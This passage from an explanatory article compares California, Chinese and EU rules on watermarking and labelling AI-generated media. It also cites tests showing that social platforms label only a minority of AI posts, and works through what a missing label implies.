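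California's law covers images, video and audio, but not text. Each marked file must carry hidden data that includes the provider, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment added duties for social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. From January 2027, they must tell users about provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and must not knowingly remove it if keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that host generative systems for others to download or use will also have to stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. That could affect some open models, though people can still remove the marking code from copies they download.

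The size of California's penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If an unmarked generator counts as one violation, a full year of penalties would total $1.825 million, which a large company could easily afford. If every unmarked picture counts separately, the total could be enormous.

China's measures require the most from platforms, which must label content according to the strength of the evidence that AI made it. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it AI-generated. If only the user says so, the label is "possibly AI-generated". If neither does but the platform finds other traces of AI generation, it must label the content "suspected AI-generated". This avoids presenting a detector's guess as fact, although readers may not notice the difference between the labels.

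The Chinese rules also ban maliciously removing, altering or forging labels, and supplying tools for doing so. A user can still ask a provider for a file without a visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Investigators who find the file while the record exists may be able to trace it to an account.

### Why copyright law pushes platforms harder

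Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive puts the main duty on the platform instead of the toolmaker. A large video or music-sharing site is liable for an unauthorised upload unless it has made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. It must also remove infringing copies after a notice and try to stop them from returning.

The directive doesn't name a technology, but no large site could check every upload against millions of works by hand. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such sites may have to use automatic recognition tools. The court upheld Article 17 because it also protects lawful uploads, and warned against filters that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful content.

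This law works because each unauthorised song has an owner who can supply a reference file and sue. An AI-generated song may infringe nobody's rights, and uploading one is usually legal, so there may be no owner to complain when a platform fails to detect it. Article 50 leaves enforcement mainly to public authorities, which have to find the unmarked content or broken marks themselves. Under other EU law, the largest platforms must reduce serious risks, and prominent labels on deepfakes are listed as one possible measure. That duty is much looser than liability for each upload.

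*Copyright Content Moderation in the EU* (Quintais, Mezei and colleagues, 2022) found that copyright law deals mostly with whether content stays available, and rarely with its visibility or income. Deezer's exclusion of AI music from recommendations and YouTube's payout rule both leave the song online. A musician who loses income through such a rule may therefore have to rely on the platform's terms or on more general laws.

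### Do platforms show the labels?

A mark does little for viewers if the platform ignores it. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta sometimes failed to label material from their own generators, even though each company controlled both the tool that made the content and the platform that displayed it.

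*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (Washington Post, 2025) describes a smaller test with one video from OpenAI's generator Sora that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. One video can't give a reliable failure rate, but the result fits Indicator's larger test.

Both tests took place before the EU and California duties began, so platforms may have improved since. The tests also used content whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Someone who strips the metadata or chooses a generator that doesn't mark its output would probably be caught less often.

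If a platform labels 30% of AI-generated posts, a viewer can infer very little from a missing label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, and the platform labels 60 of them and no human-made ones. Of the 940 unlabelled posts, 140 are AI-generated. An unlabelled post therefore has about a 15% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for a post chosen at random.
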